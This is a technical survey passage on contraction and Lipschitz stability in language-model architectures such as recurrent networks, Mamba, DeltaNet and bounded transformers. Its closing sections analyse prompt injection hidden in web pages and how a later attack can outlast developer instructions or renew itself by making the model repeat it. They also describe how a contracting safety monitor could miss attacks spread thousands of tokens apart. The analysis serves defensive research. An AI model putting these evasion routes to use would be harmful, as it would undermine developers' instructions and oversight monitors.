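An engineer who needs strict contraction can set a minimum timescale, as Humphries and Midgley did in one of their models. That model's timescale was at least 0.001, and its smallest decay rate after training was 0.912. So if two copies of any cell in the first block receive the same inputs, the difference between their states is multiplied by at most $e^{-0.000912} \approx 0.9991$ at each step. The difference falls to 1% of its initial size within about 5,050 steps. As the differences in the first block shrink, the inputs to the second block converge,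 so the whole model is contracting if its states start in a bounded range.

This brings back the memory horizon, because the model can no longer hold a value for as long as the input requires. The block certificates still aren't useful, as the first two rows of the table show. Humphries and Midgley trained each version only once and warn against comparing the versions' accuracy, so their experiment doesn't measure how much the floor reduces it.

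## Judging whether language models could be built this way

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Much of this needs only recent text, since grammar mostly depends on the last sentence or two, but some predictions depend on text from much further back.

- **Recall.** A contract may name a company on its first page and need that name again 15,000 tokens later. At a contraction rate of 0.999 and an overshoot of 1, less than one millionth of the difference between two possible names is left by then. Keeping half of it requires a rate of 0.99995.
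- **Copying.** To repeat a passage of 1,000 tokens, a model has to retain all of them. At a rate of 0.99, the trace of the first token shrinks to 0.004% while the model reads the rest, so storing it takes about 15 extra bits of precision. A shift register avoids the fading but needs a cell for every token.
- **Tracking a changing state.** The value of a variable in a program, or the position in a chess game, depends on every update so far. As with parity, no contracting network can do this for texts of unlimited length.

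### The case for stable language models in 2018

Miller and Hardt argued that stable networks are often good enough in practice. They trained simple recurrent networks (RNNs) and LSTMs on four tasks, then retrained the best ones with a constraint that made them stable. They measured word prediction by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between.

| Task | RNN | Stable RNN | LSTM | Stable LSTM |
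|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach chorales, negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Labelling words in flight queries, F1 score (higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Predicting words, perplexity (lower is better) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Predicting characters, bits per character (lower is better) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The stable networks achieved these results without any tuning of their own. The stability constraint clearly hurt only the LSTM, and only on language tasks. At the character level, it eliminated the LSTM's advantage over the simple network. Miller and Hardt suggested that a less restrictive stability condition might narrow the gap, but that some tasks may require behavior that stability rules out.

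Miller and Hardt then searched for the pairs of states that the unconstrained LSTMs were slowest to bring together on real text. Even these pairs had moved closer together after about 80 characters, or about 100 words in the word-level model. The LSTMs therefore behaved stably on the data, although nothing guaranteed it. This supports the case for stability, but it also means the comparison included no model with a long memory. As they put it, when stable and unstable models perform alike, either the task needs no long-term memory or the unstable model has none.

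Researchers now test language models on tasks that require remembering details from much earlier in the text, such as finding one entry in a long phone book. Training has also changed since 2018, when recurrent networks had to process text one step at a time, which made large ones slow to train. *ParaRNN* (2025) presents a way to train nonlinear recurrent networks in parallel and reports that even classical designs trained this way perform competitively with modern architectures.

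That result concerns speed and accuracy, and does not show that the trained networks contract. The weight clipping in the 7-billion-parameter nonlinear model doesn't show this either, unless someone proves that the clipped weights satisfy a contraction condition. Barbara and colleagues note that researchers have given comparatively little attention to scalable ways to build stable nonlinear networks, and that nobody has yet tested gain-bounded state-space models at scale.

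### Recurrences that avoid growth without forgetting

Many recent recurrent language models use a recurrence that is linear in the state, with coefficients computed from the current token. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model cannot compute parity at every length in finite precision if all its transition matrices have only nonnegative real eigenvalues. On a long run of 1s, the model applies the same matrix repeatedly. With these eigenvalues, the state either settles or keeps growing, and rounding eventually hides any further change, but the correct answer alternates at every step.

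Mamba multiplies each part of its old state by a number between 0 and 1, so it fails for this reason even when those numbers are very close to 1. Grazzi and colleagues extended the range to between $-1$ and 1 and trained models on sequences of up to 40 symbols. The table shows the best score from three runs on sequences of 40 to 256 symbols, with 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect score.

| Model | Parity | Modular arithmetic without brackets |
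|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Mamba, original range | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Mamba, extended range | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| DeltaNet, original range | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| DeltaNet, extended range | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Negative eigenvalues alone don't solve parity, because the effect of old inputs must not fade either. If each 1 in the input applies the update $h \to -h + 1$, the state alternates between 0 and 1 forever. With $h \to -0.99h + 1$, it settles near 0.5.

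DeltaNet, the other model in the table, stores associations between keys and values in a matrix $H$. For each token it computes a key $k$ of length 1, a value $v$ and a strength $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and updates

$$H_t = (I - \beta kk^\top)H_{t-1} + \beta kv^\top.$$

With $\beta = 1$, this update erases whatever the matrix held under the key $k$ and writes $v$ in its place. If two copies of the network process the same tokens, the update shrinks the difference between their matrices in the direction of $k$ and leaves it unchanged in all perpendicular directions. A value stored under a perpendicular key can therefore remain forever, which makes DeltaNet a good memory but also means that it is not contracting.

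Letting $\beta$ reach 2 means the update can become a reflection, which preserves lengths and can swap two objects. When every input swapped at most two of five objects, a one-layer DeltaNet with this extended range learned to track their order fully, while a five-layer model with the original range worked only on sequences up to slightly longer than those in training.

*DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) applies several such updates per token. Two reflections make a rotation, so two updates can rotate the state by 120 degrees, which lets the network count modulo 3. With two updates per token, one layer learned to track all reorderings of three objects, a task that took three layers with one update per token. Running time grows in proportion to the number of updates.

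Each factor in DeltaProduct's transition has a norm of at most 1, so the difference between two copies with the same inputs never grows, but the state itself can. For example, if every value has length 1, $\beta$ is 1, and each new key is perpendicular to everything already stored in the state, the state's length after $t$ tokens is $\sqrt t$, or 100 after 10,000 tokens.

| Layer | Effect of one step on the difference between two copies with the same inputs | Contracting? |
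|---|---|---|
| Linear recurrent unit | Multiplies each coordinate by a fixed factor below 1 | Yes |
| Mamba | Multiplies each coordinate by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input | Not at a useful rate, unless the timescale has a suitable minimum |
| DeltaNet | Shrinks it in one direction only | No |
| DeltaNet with extended range, DeltaProduct | Can also reflect or rotate it | No |
| Gated DeltaNet | Does the same as DeltaNet, then multiplies by a gate between 0 and 1 | Only if the gate has a maximum below 1 |

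Avoiding growth seems to be enough to keep training stable, so a designer who wants contraction only for that purpose may not need it. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNets with up to 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and the extended range caused no instability. The models were about as good as before at general language modelling and better at predicting code and mathematics.

### Finding one fact in a long text

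Recurrent models are weak at retrieval, and the usual explanation, that a fixed-size state runs out of room, does not seem to be the only cause. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) tested this explanation on two Mamba-2 models with 8 and 7.3 billion parameters. Each model received a name before the phone book, so it had to keep only one number. Accuracy still fell as the phone book grew.

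Marking the right entry with the word "target" more than doubled the larger model's accuracy on long phone books. Yarden and colleagues then recorded the gate values for the ten digits in the marked version and inserted them into the unmarked one. This raised accuracy almost to the level of the marked version. Opening the gates even wider brought it close to perfect. The state therefore had enough room for the number, but the model often failed to write it strongly enough.

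The delay arises inside the network. Without the mark, a token's internal representation takes nearly ten layers to show clearly that the token matters, and the gates reflect this only several layers later. By then, the number has already passed through many of the layers that should have stored it.

Contraction would add another obstacle because it guarantees forgetting. Once the model has stored the number, its gates must stay almost closed for the rest of the phone book. A contracting model loses a fixed share of the stored information at every token, so at a rate of 0.999 it keeps less than 0.06% after another 7,500 tokens. But Yarden and colleagues' results also show that allowing a model to remember isn't enough to make it retrieve well.

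Capacity does matter when the question comes last. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) studies a task in which a model reads $n$ bits and then a position, and must combine the bit at that position with the parity of the whole string. A model made only of Gated DeltaNet layers needs a state of at least $n-1$ bits, however much intermediate text it writes before answering. It has to store the string before the position arrives, so the limit applies to any recurrent network with a fixed-size state, contracting or not.

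A model made only of attention layers can look up the bit but struggles with parity. At constant precision, it needs intermediate text whose length grows as a power of the input length. One DeltaNet layer and two attention layers together solve the task without intermediate text. The transitions in Steifer's DeltaNet layer have no negative eigenvalues, so the task includes every bit twice to make parity possible. This repetition would not help in exact arithmetic, because the product of two such transitions has no negative eigenvalue either. The construction can therefore work only through rounding. Steifer notes that allowing negative eigenvalues would make the repetition unnecessary.

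### Why attention does not fit the definition

An attention layer stores a key and a value for every token so far. For each new token, it compares a query with all the stored keys and averages the values, giving more weight to better matches. Its memory therefore grows with the text, but contraction is defined by comparing states of a fixed size.

Treating the whole store as one very large state doesn't help, because if two copies read different first pages and then the same text, their entries for the first pages stay different forever. The layer can also give nearly all its weight to a single matching entry, however old it is. A layer that keeps only the last $T$ tokens does forget, like a shift register, but its horizon is fixed.

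Ordinary attention has no global Lipschitz bound either, because it multiplies inputs by each other. Suppose tokens are single numbers, all learned weights are 1, and the text is 100 followed by 0. The second output is the average of the two tokens, 50. Changing the 0 to 0.01 raises the attention weight on the first token from 50% to 73%, and the output to about 73. The output changes more than 2,000 times as much as the input, and replacing 100 with a larger number increases this ratio.

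*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to give attention a Lipschitz bound. One replaces the product of query and key with a negative squared distance, which gives a finite bound, but the bound weakens as the text gets longer. Another also replaces layer normalization and the skip connections. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified robustness comparable to that of convolutional networks, and they consider the existing methods more useful for stabilizing training. *LipNeXt* (2026) shows that a Lipschitz-bounded network can have billions of parameters. It leaves out attention and uses simple shifts to combine information from different positions, so it does not solve the problem for attention.

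### Transformers with an enforced bound

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text. They limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training step, removed layer normalization, scaled down the attention scores and replaced each skip connection with a weighted average. They measured accuracy as the share of next tokens that the model predicted correctly.

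| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| Strictest weight limit | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| Looser limit | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| Loosest limit | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

Only the bound of 10 is small enough to be meaningful, and the model that meets it loses almost half the accuracy. The enormous bounds come from combining worst cases layer by layer, as in the Mamba certificates, and are probably a poor guide to the models' true sensitivity. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in the last model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. A better method of calculating the bound might therefore considerably reduce the apparent loss of accuracy.

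On a small collection of Shakespeare's works, a three-layer transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached a lower loss than a published baseline (1.29 against 1.47). Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. The two models also used different optimizers, so the result shows that a small bounded transformer can work, but it doesn't show that the bound improved performance.

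Even a Lipschitz bound of 10 offers little protection against changes to the text. In these models, the vectors that represent two different tokens can be up to 2 apart, so the bound allows one replaced token to change the output scores by up to 20 in root-mean-square terms, enough to make a near-certain next token very unlikely. Such a bound is more useful for images and sensor readings, which can change by tiny amounts. It also doesn't require the influence of earlier tokens to fade, so the first token may still affect the last prediction as strongly as the bound allows.

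### What happens when the model writes

A language model that generates text is in a feedback loop, because each token it chooses becomes its next input. Two copies in slightly different states may choose different tokens. They then receive different inputs, so contraction no longer brings them together.

An extreme example is a model that stores only the last token and repeats it. Each step completely overwrites the state, so the state contracts as fast as possible. But if one copy starts with "yes" and another with "no", each repeats its own token forever.

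The small-gain argument for feedback loops doesn't apply here because choosing a token is a discontinuous step. An arbitrarily small change in the scores can change which token is chosen, so this step has no finite gain.

Contraction still helps until the texts differ. Suppose two copies of a model have read the same prompt, their probabilities for the next token differ by 0.1%, and this difference shrinks by 1% with every token they agree on. If the copies share random numbers in a way that makes them agree as often as possible, the chance that they ever choose different tokens is at most $0.001/(1-0.99)$, or 10%. If they sample independently, they will usually choose different tokens almost immediately.

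Feedback also lets the model work around forgetting. A contracting model can compute parity by writing the running answer after each bit, because it then needs to retain only the last few tokens. It can keep a name or an instruction available by repeating it every few hundred tokens. The text serves as external memory, and the guarantee doesn't cover the combined system of a model and its external memory.

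### Attacks and instructions fade alike

Forgetting seems attractive as a defence against malicious instructions hidden in web pages. In a contracting model, the instructions would lose their influence on the state at a known rate, as long as the later inputs were the same as they would have been without them.

An instruction not to reveal private data would fade at the same rate. At a contraction rate of 0.999 and an overshoot of 1, an instruction from 5,000 tokens ago can retain at most 0.7% of its influence, while an attack from 500 tokens ago can retain up to 61%. The guarantee depends only on the age of a text, not on who wrote it. Since developers usually put their instructions at the beginning, a later attack can retain more of its influence than they do.

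A program can fix this by supplying the instruction as an extra input at every step, so that the model doesn't have to remember it. Two copies of the model with the same instruction but different histories then converge if they receive the same later text. This is the most promising use of contraction in a language model, but it guarantees only that the model keeps receiving the instruction, not that the model will follow it.

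The same-input condition is also a serious limitation. If the malicious passage changes a single token that the model writes, the later inputs differ. An attacker could tell the model to keep repeating the passage, which would renew its influence each time.

### Guarantees for part of a model

Some recent language models already combine recurrent layers with attention. Steifer describes Qwen3-Next, whose 48 layers alternate between runs of Gated DeltaNet and attention, and Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model in which Gated DeltaNet replaces most attention layers. A designer could make the recurrent layers contracting by limiting their gates and leave long-term recall to attention.

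The complete model would then have no forgetting guarantee. In contracting layers below the first attention layer, the states of two copies reading the same text would still converge. Layers above it could receive different inputs in the two copies forever, because attention can always bring back an old difference between them. Limiting the gates would also make the recurrent layers worse at tracking a changing state, and that ability is the main reason for combining them with attention.

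The feedforward part of a robust recurrent deep network (R2DN) could instead be a transformer with a Lipschitz bound of 1. Such a model could read 1,000 tokens at each step and carry only a contracting state between steps. With a contraction rate of 0.9 per step, its horizon would be about 43,000 tokens when the ratio in the horizon formula is 100. Nobody appears to have tried this on language, and the results of Newhouse and colleagues suggest that the bound on the transformer would substantially reduce the model's performance.

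A designer can also certify individual parts of an existing transformer. *BlockCert* (2025) proves local Lipschitz bounds for selected feedforward parts of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. It has to assume the corresponding property for the other blocks, so its bound for the whole model depends on that assumption.

The guarantee is easiest to use in a separate monitor that reads a language model's text and raises an alarm but writes nothing. If a passage disrupts a contracting monitor's state, the effect fades at a known rate once the passage ends. But because earlier text fades too, the monitor would miss an attack whose parts lie thousands of tokens apart and only look suspicious together. The monitor also couldn't hold an alarm on indefinitely, so an ordinary program would have to do that.
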